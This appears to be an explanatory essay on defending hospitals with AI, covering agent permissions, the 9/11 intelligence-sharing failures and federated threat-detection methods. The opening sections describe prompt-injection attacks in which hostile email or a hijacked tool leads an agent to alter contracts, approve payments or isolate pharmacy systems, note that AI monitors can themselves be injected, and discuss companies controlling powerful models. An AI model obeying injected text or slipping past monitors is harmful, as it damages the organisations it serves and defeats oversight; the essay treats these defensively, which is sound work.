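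In the confused-deputy problem, someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its own authority for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that handles a company's purchases and has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. This triggers no alerts, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

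In the hospital, a hostile email might lead the model to ignore a particular account or disconnect the pharmacy from the network. The sender wouldn't need a password, and each permission the hospital gave the model would make a successful email more valuable. An attacker who fools one analyst with an email has to start again with the next, but the same text may work on every copy of a model.

The guidance recommends assigning reading and acting to separate agents, checking permissions at every request, and asking a person before any action with severe effects. The hospital's email service, for example, could have no power to isolate machines and could send the isolating service only a machine's number and a reason from a fixed list, so the attacker's text would not reach the isolating service. The email service might still identify the wrong machine, so the isolating service would need its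 own limit on what it does at another service's request. A single model that both reads the email and controls isolation has no such barrier.

A second AI system that monitors the first is also vulnerable, because it reads the first one's output. The October practices tell developers to treat that output as if it might contain an attack on the monitor.

However, those practices exclude prompt injection from their definition of a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies count an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departed from its mandate without outside interference. A TechRadar article calls it a blind spot, and for the model's users it is one. If a hospital's defensive AI isolates the pharmacy's systems, the hospital faces the same emergency whether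 or not an attacker caused it, and may need days to find out.

### Who may use a model that can attack?

Defenders have to find a software flaw before they can repair it, but attackers can use the same knowledge to break in. AI companies therefore restrict access to the models that are most capable at cyber security. OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, and Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models. Selected organisations can use abilities withheld from the public, which gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

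The company decides who counts as a defender, and so which hospitals get the better protection. Its own leaders may be the hardest people for it to refuse. Forethought predicts that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity, and that heads of state could do the same, citing national security.

Public officials also take part in the selection. US Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that this status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. Published criteria would at least let a rejected hospital challenge the decision.

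An organisation can also lose access to the model that defends it. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* carried a headline that Anthropic had suspended its top models after a US export control order. A hospital that relied on a suspended model for its defence would have to find another model, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, extends this worry to whole states. It argues that defenders will need AI to counter AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. For now the leading companies' models are only months apart in ability, so a government can change suppliers. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and only the leading company's models might be able to stop an attack by those same models. "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude,"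 the author writes, referring to Anthropic's models. The police and the army would then depend on one company, which could train its models to obey its chief executive or refuse to sell them.

That outcome requires a sudden acceleration that may never come, but ordinary dependence can arise without one. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who could work without a particular model, the model's supplier has power over the hospital even when competitors sell something equally good.

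Planned Obsolescence would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. The first rule would spread power, but it would also let criminals buy strong attack tools, which restricted access is meant to prevent. Forethought's recommendation avoids much of this difficulty because companies would share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders instead of every buyer, though somebody would still have to choose the stakeholders. Forethought also advises governments against merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make that necessary.

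### Is a cautious defender too slow?

The five countries' May 2026 guidance advises organisations never to give agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises them to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counted more than 100 recommendations and noted that the guidance is not legally binding. Taken literally, the advice rules out giving an AI defender control over a hospital's network, because the network is critical and holds sensitive data.

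According to GovTech Review, the Australian agency assessed after the Hugging Face breach that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. Like the NCSC, it recommended that organisations start with lower-risk uses and give an agent more autonomy and privileges as their confidence grows.

One of the agencies' May recommendations could create a single point of failure. Under it, a centralised service would check every request an agent makes against the organisation's policy. This protects well against an agent that exceeds its role, but a fault in the service could stop every agent at once, and an intruder who took control of it could approve any request.

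The usual argument against limiting a defensive AI's authority is that attacks move quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that participants in a NIST workshop of more than 400 people warned that both automated attacks and failures of the AI agents themselves may unfold faster than human responders can react. A defensive AI that starts isolating healthy scanners could finish before anyone notices.

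Stopping a defender that has gone wrong may also take more than disconnecting one machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explained that a compromised agent can keep acting through other tools and services it has access to, so containing it may require revoking its credentials. In an integrated design, revoking them would disable the hospital's whole defence. If the compromised agent only inspected email attachments, the hospital could revoke its credentials and keep its other defences running.

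Speed is a good reason to let software take some actions without approval, but not much of a reason to give it broad access. A small service can isolate a ward computer as quickly as a model that also reads the personnel files. The May guidance leaves room for such automatic actions, since it calls for human approval mainly where a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. That would cover deleting patient records but not isolating a receptionist's computer for an hour. The decision is harder if an intruder reaches the pharmacy database at three in the morning. Isolating it may be urgent, but wards could lose access to prescriptions, and the only administrator who can approve the step may be asleep.

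## What does defence lose when information is kept apart?

Dividing a hospital's defences among separate services limits the harm each can do, but an intruder may then leave only a faint sign with each service, too little for any of them to raise an alarm. Intelligence officials call a version of this problem "stovepiping", where information stays inside one organisation or channel and others who need it do not see it. The best-documented example comes from the two years before al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies held several leads to the plot. The official inquiries into those leads contain the strongest case for an integrated design, but also considerable evidence that integration alone would not have been enough.

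### How the CIA and FBI lost Mihdhar and Hazmi

In January 2000, acting on information from the NSA, the CIA tracked a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It obtained photographs from the meeting and learned that he held a multiple-entry US visa, but lost him when he moved on to Bangkok. The CIA did not add him to the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted officials when he next applied for a visa or arrived at an airport. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes a draft message that would have told the FBI about the visa but was not sent before the attacks.

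In March 2000 the CIA's bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of Mihdhar's companions, had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, several people opened the cable and none acted on it. The officer who had handled the Malaysian meeting had moved on to other work. Mihdhar had entered the United States on the same day as Hazmi. The two men settled in San Diego, used their real names and lived for a time with an FBI informant. The Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers in San Diego Weren’t Hiding* reported a congressional inquiry's view that the government may have lost its best chance of detecting the plot because the local FBI was not told.

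In October 2000 suicide bombers killed 17 sailors on the American destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. The following January, a source who worked with both the FBI and the CIA was shown a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. He was 90 per cent certain that the man in it was Khallad, a bin Laden aide who had helped direct the bombing. The identification linked Mihdhar, who had met the man, to the attack. The source's FBI contact never learned of it because he did not understand the source's languages, the CIA officer beside him usually did not translate, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA cables that he had no access to. He and the CIA officer were friends, and the Commission treated the episode as an example of how gaps can open despite goodwill.

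On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst whom the Commission calls "Jane" showed three of the photographs to the New York agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why the pictures were taken and where the others were. Jane had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but a notice on them barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators unless a Justice Department office agreed. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

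The search for Mihdhar began in late August, after an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA reread the old cables in her free time and found the one about Los Angeles. A day later she and Jane learned that Mihdhar had returned in July. He and Hazmi were added to the watchlist on 24 August. Jane sent her request to the New York office on 28 August and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. It assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before. He checked local records and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September he wrote to the Los Angeles office. That morning Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. The Commission thought that a search with more people and a different approach might, with luck, have found them, and that the government could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole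 case.

Access to the CIA's files would not by itself have prevented this, because some FBI employees already had it. Five worked in the bin Laden unit at various times. One tried to read every incoming cable but found there were too many for one person. His successor did not think reading them all was his job, and a third chose which cables to read by their subject lines. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) found that the two agencies had no written agreement on these employees' duties. CIA staff believed at least one of them was there to make sure information reached the FBI, but the FBI employees did not see that as their role.

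### The Phoenix memo and the arrest of Moussaoui

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, having noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa data on applicants, but it did none of this. Most of the memo's listed recipients never saw it, because the FBI's case software notified them only if somebody had assigned them a task. The agent was more worried about bombs on aircraft than suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission doubted that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

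That case concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August and soon suspected that he was planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they had too little evidence for a criminal warrant. To get a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) instead, they had to show that he was an agent of a foreign power, such as a foreign terrorist group. French officials connected him with a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters judged this link insufficient. When a headquarters agent complained that the request seemed designed to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane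 into the World Trade Center.

There was better evidence about Moussaoui. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with American investigators, recognised him from al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. British officials passed on similar intelligence on 13 September, the day they received it. The CIA's director, George Tenet, had heard about the case on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and did not discuss it with anyone at the FBI or the White House.

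### What the "wall" actually forbade

The separation between intelligence and criminal investigations, which officials called "the wall", was a safeguard against mandate expansion. Under J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972, the FBI had spied on politicians and dissidents. In 1978 Congress passed FISA, which let the surveillance court approve the monitoring of foreign powers and their agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Judges and the Justice Department took the law to mean that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance, so that prosecutors could not use it to get around the stricter criminal rules.

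*Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study for the Commission's staff, traced how the separation grew. After a spy case in 1994, the Justice Department office that took applications to the court began to control what prosecutors heard, and a senior FBI official warned agents that contacting prosecutors without the office's permission was a "career stopper". Formal procedures issued in July 1995 required the FBI to share relevant information with the department's Criminal Division, but barred prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance. The procedures did not restrict sharing among FBI agents.

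Other restrictions spread beyond their original targets. In December 1999 the attorney general approved surveillance of three people abroad on condition that criminal investigators could see the results only with permission. The NSA could not easily tell which of its reports drew on that surveillance, so it put a notice of this restriction on all its reports about bin Laden. In November 2000, after the surveillance court tightened its rules, the NSA restricted all its counterterrorism reports for a similar reason.

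Some of the obstacles in 2001 were real. The FBI could not search Moussaoui's laptop under FISA without a link to a foreign power, and the notice on the NSA reports did apply to Jane in June, though she could have asked for permission and did not. Others were mistakes. In August Jane told a criminal investigator on the Cole case that the wall kept him out of the search for Mihdhar and that he had to destroy his copy of her request. He wrote back, "Someday someone will die." He could have searched under the existing Cole investigation, and the NSA had approved giving him its information. Headquarters also feared the surveillance court's reaction and ordered Minneapolis not to open a criminal case against Moussaoui, although no rule forbade one. When headquarters gave up on the FISA warrant, the agents were free to try for a criminal warrant again, but none of them thought of it.

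Grewe concluded that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared", a finding the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the government declassified her study. This contradicted Attorney General John Ashcroft, who had blamed the 1995 documents. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, told the Commission that the primary-purpose rule itself discouraged intelligence investigators from working with law enforcement. Grewe's account of what the law allowed is more convincing, but Thompson's point helps explain why so many conscientious people misread it. Officials who shared too much could lose a surveillance order or their careers, while those who shared too little usually faced no consequences. A hospital that punished its security services for every improper disclosure to each other, but never for failing to disclose, could expect them to withhold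 information they were allowed to share.

### The Commission's remedies

*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, treats poor information sharing as a symptom. It argues that in every missed opportunity, nobody was firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from any agency, assign tasks and track progress. The chapter recommends a National Counterterrorism Center, a single director over the intelligence agencies, a shared information network, stronger oversight by Congress and a stronger FBI. It also recommends that agencies separate a report's contents from its secret sources so that more people can read the contents.

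The proposed centre was only partly integrated. It would pool intelligence and plan operations, but the CIA, the FBI and the military would carry them out. Its defensive authority would include access to almost all the information and a share in decisions, but no power to act. An agency head who objected to a task could take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president. Even so, the Commission acknowledged that the arrangement might "concentrate too much power in one place" and wanted a law or executive order to define its limits.

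The government adopted much of this. The Patriot Act had already changed FISA so that foreign intelligence needed to be only a "significant purpose" of surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* notes that later laws required agencies to exchange information about terrorist threats. In December 2004 Congress created the Director of National Intelligence and put the counterterrorism centre into law. The new director got less control over money and staff than the Commission had wanted, because the Pentagon kept much of its authority over its own intelligence agencies. *Information Sharing*, a chapter in the 2005 report of a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, found that the centre had connected dozens of networks but that legal and policy barriers still limited what one agency's representatives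 could see.

### How much does combining signals help?

Suppose that one traveller in 100,000 is an attacker, and that a certain sign is 20 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. That figure of 20 is the sign's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is an attacker after somebody observes the sign equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio:

- one sign: 20 to 99,999, or about 0.02 per cent
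- two independent signs: 400 to 99,999, or about 0.4 per cent
- three independent signs: 8,000 to 99,999, or about 7 per cent

Suppose ten of a million travellers are attackers, and each of three warning signs appears independently in 80 per cent of attackers and 4 per cent of everyone else. Checking for one sign picks out eight attackers and about 40,000 innocent people, far too many to investigate. Checking for all three picks out about five attackers and 64 innocent people, which a field office could manage. If three agencies hold one sign each and never compare them, each is left with its own list of about 40,000. However, requiring all three signs misses about half the attackers.

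The agencies do not necessarily have to pool their files to get this benefit. Call the signs conditionally independent if, among attackers, having one sign makes the others no more or less likely, and the same is true among everyone else. The joint likelihood ratio is then the product of the separate ones:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | attacker) / P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | other) = L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each agency can calculate its own ratio from its raw data (x) and send only that number (L). Whoever multiplies the three numbers gets exactly the same probability as someone who has read every file, provided that the agencies can tell their files concern the same person. Federated detection, in which participants keep their raw data and share only what they compute from it, uses this kind of result.

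Multiplying the ratios can overstate or understate suspicion when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If two agencies both heard the same rumour from the same informant, multiplying their ratios of 20 gives 400 when the true figure is 20, and an innocent person looks 20 times as suspicious as he should. Dependence can also hide an attack. Suppose that in a given month 10 per cent of ordinary hospital accounts have a password reset and 10 per cent make a large download, independently, so that 1 per cent do both, while 10 per cent of hijacked accounts do both and the rest do neither. Each event alone is equally common in both groups, so a service that sees only one event calculates a ratio of 1, and the product is also 1. A service that saw both events would calculate a ratio of 10.

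The June 2001 meeting had a similar difficulty. The New York agents knew the Middle Eastern facility from investigating the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa, so the NSA's information about Mihdhar would have meant much more to them than to most readers. An analyst without that background would probably have given them a number that was too low. Somebody had to let the agents read the report, or ask them the right question, to get its full value.

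### The bomb attempt of 25 December 2009

The new counterterrorism centre faced a test on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. A month earlier, his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. American agencies also had fragmentary reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack and working with a Nigerian.

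According to the White House review published in January 2010, analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism centre had access to the relevant information but failed to connect it. Because of a misspelt name, State Department staff at first believed that Abdulmutallab had no valid visa. Watchlist staff did not search every database available to them. In a report that May, the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure and found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. Abdulmutallab's name was in the centre's main database, among roughly half a million others, but not on the much shorter list of people barred from flying.

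This evidence weakens the claim that access is the main problem. The agencies had overlapping duties so that one could catch what another missed, but the overlap may also have let each assume that another was following the lead.

### Noise, rival views and fusion centres

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that American officials had many signals of Japan's intentions in 1941, but that these were hard to pick out from a much larger number of reports that pointed elsewhere, which she called noise. The signals look obvious after an attack because everyone then knows which reports to ignore. In 2001 the president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles about bin Laden before 11 September, but most of that year's threats seemed to concern targets overseas. Sharing more reports would have added noise as well as signals.

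In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, another passage of its report, the Commission criticised the CIA's counterterrorism staff for never listing the telltale signs of a suicide hijacking, such as a suspected terrorist seeking to train on large jets. Such a list would have given somebody a reason to compare the Phoenix memo with the Moussaoui file.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, objected to the Commission's plan in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He doubted that any organisation could reliably foresee such attacks, and thought that an inquiry into a single failure would exaggerate what reorganisation could achieve. He argued that a national director would add a layer through which information had to pass, and might impose one view where separate agencies would have offered several. The last objection is serious for defensive AI, because an assumption built into one central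 model could cause the whole defence to miss an attack. But separate agencies can offer useful rival views only if each has enough information to disagree, and the New York agents in June 2001 lacked that information.

Pooling information can also produce reports that are not worth reading. After 2001, states and cities set up more than 70 fusion centres, where local police and federal officials combine information about possible threats. A bipartisan Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of the centres' reports to the Department of Homeland Security, from 2009 and 2010. In 2012 it said it had found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The department had cancelled 188 of 610 draft reports, some for lacking useful information and others for risking violations of people's rights. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and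 its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. It replied that the review was out of date and overlooked the centres' help with criminal investigations and with passing federal warnings to local police. Those benefits may be real, but help with ordinary crime is a weak justification for a counterterrorism programme.

### What wide access cost in 2010

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior US army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of government documents and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaks. About 250,000 were State Department cables from around the world. The department had made them available on a military network with hundreds of thousands of users as part of the effort to share more information after 2001, which greatly increased the damage that one analyst's account could do.

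The State Department cut its cable database off from that network in November 2010, so analysts who had been using it properly lost access too. A narrower control, such as a limit on bulk copying, could have prevented much of the damage while still letting people open the single documents they needed. An analyst in Iraq might need a cable about Turkey, but would be unlikely to need a quarter of a million cables in a few weeks. Such a limit would also slow down an intruder who had stolen an analyst's password.

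### Which failures would integration have prevented?

Integration would have helped most in January and June 2001, when one agency had information about Mihdhar that investigators in another were looking for. A search across both agencies' files could have turned up his visa in minutes. But sharing only his name and passport details might have been enough. If the CIA had put them on the watchlist in January 2000, an airport officer could have stopped him without learning how the CIA had found him.

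Several of the failures each happened within one agency, so merging agencies would have made little difference. The CIA had the March 2000 cable, and the FBI had the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case. In August 2001 the CIA's bin Laden unit learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks, used the nickname Mukhtar. Nobody connected this with reports from the spring about a Mukhtar who seemed to be planning terrorist attacks. The CIA had given responsibility for Mohammed to a branch that hunted fugitives and did not analyse intelligence.

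These cases needed attention, which was scarce. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he had had 500 analysts working on threats from bin Laden instead of two. The public was not pressing for more, and the 9/11 Commission (2004) found no major national poll in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 that asked about terrorism. An AI model could read every cable, which the FBI's representative at the CIA could not. It would still need a person or another service to deal with its alarms, and if each alarm had a 7 per cent chance of being real, about 13 out of 14 would be false.

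Other failures came from the lack of a mandate. On 5 July 2001 the CIA briefed several domestic agencies about the al-Qaeda threat, but nobody told the agencies what to do. Those present understood that they must not send warnings to their field offices, and an immigration official who asked for a summary she could pass on never received one. Somebody can be responsible for a case without having all the data or the means to act. In the hospital, one service could have the duty to follow each suspicious account until a person closes the case. It could query the email and login services and request evidence from them, but have no power to isolate a machine.

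The FBI's Minneapolis office and its headquarters had much the same facts about Moussaoui but judged them differently, so pooling the facts would not have settled their dispute. Headquarters had the authority, and its message to other agencies on 4 September left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui meant to hijack a plane. The Minneapolis supervisor then sent the agent to tell staff at the local office of the Federal Aviation Administration in person. They appear to have done nothing with the warning, but they would not have heard it if headquarters had been the only channel.

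## Can threats be detected jointly without pooling the raw data?

Suppose ten hospitals suspect that one intruder is moving between them. Copying all their login records and emails into a shared database would show the connections, but it would also let whoever ran the database read every nurse's correspondence, and a single theft would expose all ten hospitals. Federated detection tries to find the connections without pooling the data. Exchanging likelihood ratios is enough when the evidence is independent and the hospitals know it concerns the same person. Other cases need other methods, which differ in what they reveal, how much computing they take and which attacks they miss.

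### The five parts of structured transparency

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use "structured transparency" to mean any arrangement that enforces rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the totals but not how anyone voted. They divide the problem into five parts and illustrate them with a letter.

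Input privacy lets people process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a letter in a sealed envelope. Output privacy prevents the recipient from working back from the result to facts the sender wanted to withhold, as when the writer leaves private matters out of the letter. Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from, as a signature does for a letter. Output verification lets the recipient check that the processing was correct, as an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody altered the letter. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement, as when the letter travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

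The ten hospitals would need all five protections. Encrypting their records during a search would give input privacy, but they would also need output privacy, because a result that named the hospital where a stolen password had worked would reveal whose security was weak. Input verification would keep an intruder from submitting invented logins, and output verification would show that the agreed search was run. Without flow governance, the coordinator could change the search to look for nurses who contact newspapers instead of intruders.

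Trask and colleagues also describe three obstacles. First, anyone who receives information can copy it. Second, information often comes in bundles, so a doorman who needs only someone's age also sees the address on their driver's licence. Third, an overseer who inspects the data to prevent misuse could also misuse it. They argue that cryptography can often remove the last two obstacles, but that nothing can fully solve the copying problem.

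### Sharing indicators

The simplest method is to share descriptions of attacks, which many security teams do with a free program called MISP. For example, an analyst at one hospital creates an "event" and adds indicators, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint calculated from the file). The analyst chooses whether to share the event with the hospital's own staff, a defined community or everyone, and MISP copies it to the chosen partners' servers. The partners' security software can then search its logs for the indicators or block them.

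The partners learn the indicators, any notes the analyst attaches and usually which organisation was attacked. They do not see the emails or logins in which the analyst found the evidence. Sharing takes almost no computing, but staff have to write and check the entries, and an address that belongs to a shared cloud server can make partners block a legitimate website. Attackers can also change their addresses within hours. An attacker with access to a member's account can read the list to find out which of his servers to replace.

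### Matching encrypted lists

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Exchanging hashes of the entries would not be safe. If the entries are IPv4 addresses, for example, there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities, so a computer could hash them all and find which address produced each hash.

In one solution, hospital A turns each address into a number, raises it to a secret power a, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. It sends the results to hospital B, which raises each one to its own secret power b in the same way and returns them in the same order. B also sends its own addresses, converted using the power b, and A raises those to the power a. An address on both lists ends up with the same value, because (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. For example, suppose the prime is 23, the secret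 powers are a = 5 and b = 7, and an address on both lists becomes the number 3. A sends 13, which B turns into 9. B sends 2, which A also turns into 9. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly recover the secret powers.

A learns which addresses match and how long B's list is. B learns only the length of A's list, unless A tells it the result. The method requires several large calculations for every entry and finds only exact matches, so an intruder who uses a new address at each hospital will escape it. A dishonest participant can also fill a list with guesses. For example, someone who had hijacked A's system could submit the addresses of his own servers and learn which ones B had noticed. Limiting the length and frequency of lists makes this harder, but it also limits how many real suspicions A can check.

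Banks have tried a similar query. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported experiments with 13 institutions on sharing insights about fraud. In one, participants could verify each other's intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time. In its announcement, Swift credits "privacy-enhancing technologies" but does not name the technique or give an error rate for this experiment.

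### Training a model together

Lists help only with indicators that somebody has already identified. To recognise new variants, the hospitals might want a model trained on all their traffic. *Class-Competence Aggregation* (2026) points out that organisations often cannot pool such records because of privacy rules and confidentiality, and that sending them all to one place would take too much bandwidth.

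In federated learning, a coordinating server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own records and sends back the changed model, or just the changes, which are called an update. The server averages the results and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. In the standard method, federated averaging, hospital k starts from the shared model wₜ and takes one or more steps of the form

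w ← w − η∇Fₖ(w)

where w stands for the model's adjustable numbers, Fₖ measures its error on the hospital's own records, ∇Fₖ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the hospital finishes with wₖ, the server calculates

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

where nₖ is the number of records at hospital k and n is the total. If a hospital with 3,000 records arrives at 0.2 for one of these numbers, and another with 1,000 records arrives at 0.6, the shared model gets 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

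The server could learn a good deal from the separate updates. Secure aggregation hides them by adding random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 4 + 5 + 2 = 11
- B sends 7 − 5 + 8 = 10
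- C sends 1 − 2 − 8 = −9

The server adds the messages 11, 10 and −9 and gets 12, which is also the sum of the three updates, 4, 7 and 1. It never receives the updates themselves. In practice, the masks come from such a large range that each message looks random.

The server learns the total and who took part, and every hospital receives the finished model, but nobody receives the raw records. Training takes many rounds of communication, though, and the masks no longer cancel if C loses its connection after A and B have sent their messages. Practical systems therefore use secret sharing, which lets the remaining hospitals reconstruct the missing masks.

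### Adding noise to the answer

Even a total can give someone away. If the hospitals publish how many staff accounts contacted a suspicious server, and publish it again after one nurse leaves, the difference reveals whether she was among them. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

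P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

For a simple count, the procedure can add noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with an average size of 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average. That hardly matters if 2,000 accounts contacted the server, but if only three did, the noise will be larger than the true count about 74 per cent of the time. Raising ε to 1 reduces that to about 5 per cent but weakens privacy. Privacy also weakens as more answers are released, because ten answers at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 1.

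In federated learning, each hospital can limit the size of its update, and the server can add noise to the total. A hospital that distrusts the server can add the noise to its own update before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. If ten hospitals each add the full amount of noise, the typical error in the total is √10 (about 3.2) times as large as when the server adds it once. Either way, the noise reduces accuracy most for the rare events that a defender most wants to notice.

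### What federated training loses when participants see different attacks

Federated averaging works well if every participant sees a similar mix of traffic, but real organisations see different mixes. A children's hospital and a university clinic, for example, use different machines and attract different attackers.

*Class-Competence Aggregation* tested an extreme case with CIC-DDoS2019, a public collection of denial-of-service attacks that researchers recorded in a test network. Such attacks flood a server with traffic to make it unusable. The experiment split the data among five participants so that some kinds of attack were concentrated in one place, and compared federated averaging with a model trained on all the data. Federated averaging scored 42.53 points lower on macro-F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms for each kind of traffic and weights every kind equally. Federated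 averaging also scored zero in every run on one attack, which bounces traffic off directory servers.

The failure arose mainly in the model's output layer, which chooses between the kinds of attack. A participant that has never seen a given kind of attack trains the model never to report it, and four such participants can outweigh the one that has. An earlier remedy gave every participant a small shared set of examples, but this brings back some of the data sharing that federated learning is meant to avoid. The paper instead proposes combining the output layers differently, without shared data. It also reports a score of 99.56 per cent, 0.28 points below that of the corresponding central model, so a large loss is not inevitable.

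Less extreme differences between participants' data do less damage. In *EdgeDetect* (2026), another test of federated intrusion detection, performance fell smoothly as those differences grew. The F1 score for harmless traffic dropped only from 0.989 to 0.971, but scores fell most for rarer attacks and those that resemble other traffic. Outside security, *Med-MMFL* (2026) found that federated training on medical data usually performed within 1 to 1.5 per cent of central training, though the gap was nearly 7 per cent on one set of chest X-rays.

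Many published comparisons understate how much performance a security team would lose by using federated instead of central training. If an attack accounts for 1 per cent of traffic, a model that always misses it can still be 99 per cent accurate. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), using data unrelated to security, found a wider gap between federated and central training in macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, than in accuracy. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) compared several federated methods for detecting network attacks under very uneven conditions but left out a central model, so it can help a hospital choose between federated methods but not decide whether to use one.

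### Project Aurora and the Swift test

Money launderers move funds through accounts at many banks, much as an intruder might move through several hospitals. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, used this problem to compare ways of sharing data. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) created artificial payments between people and businesses in several countries and hid laundering schemes among them. Some schemes passed money through layers of accounts, and others split it into sums too small for banks to report.

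The project tested ordinary rules, machine learning at single banks, and four kinds of collaboration. The aim was to encrypt all the data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted transactions were too large even for a system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The pooled arrangements therefore encrypted only the details that identified people and added noise to the payments.

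| Arrangement | What leaves each bank | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at each bank | nothing | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Machine learning at each bank | nothing | more than twice as many as rules | about 40% |
| National pools | protected payments | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Federated learning among all banks | model updates | slightly under 70% | about 40% |
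| National pools, with federated learning between countries | protected payments, within the country | about 70% | over 75% |
| One cross-border pool | protected payments | about 75% | about 80% |

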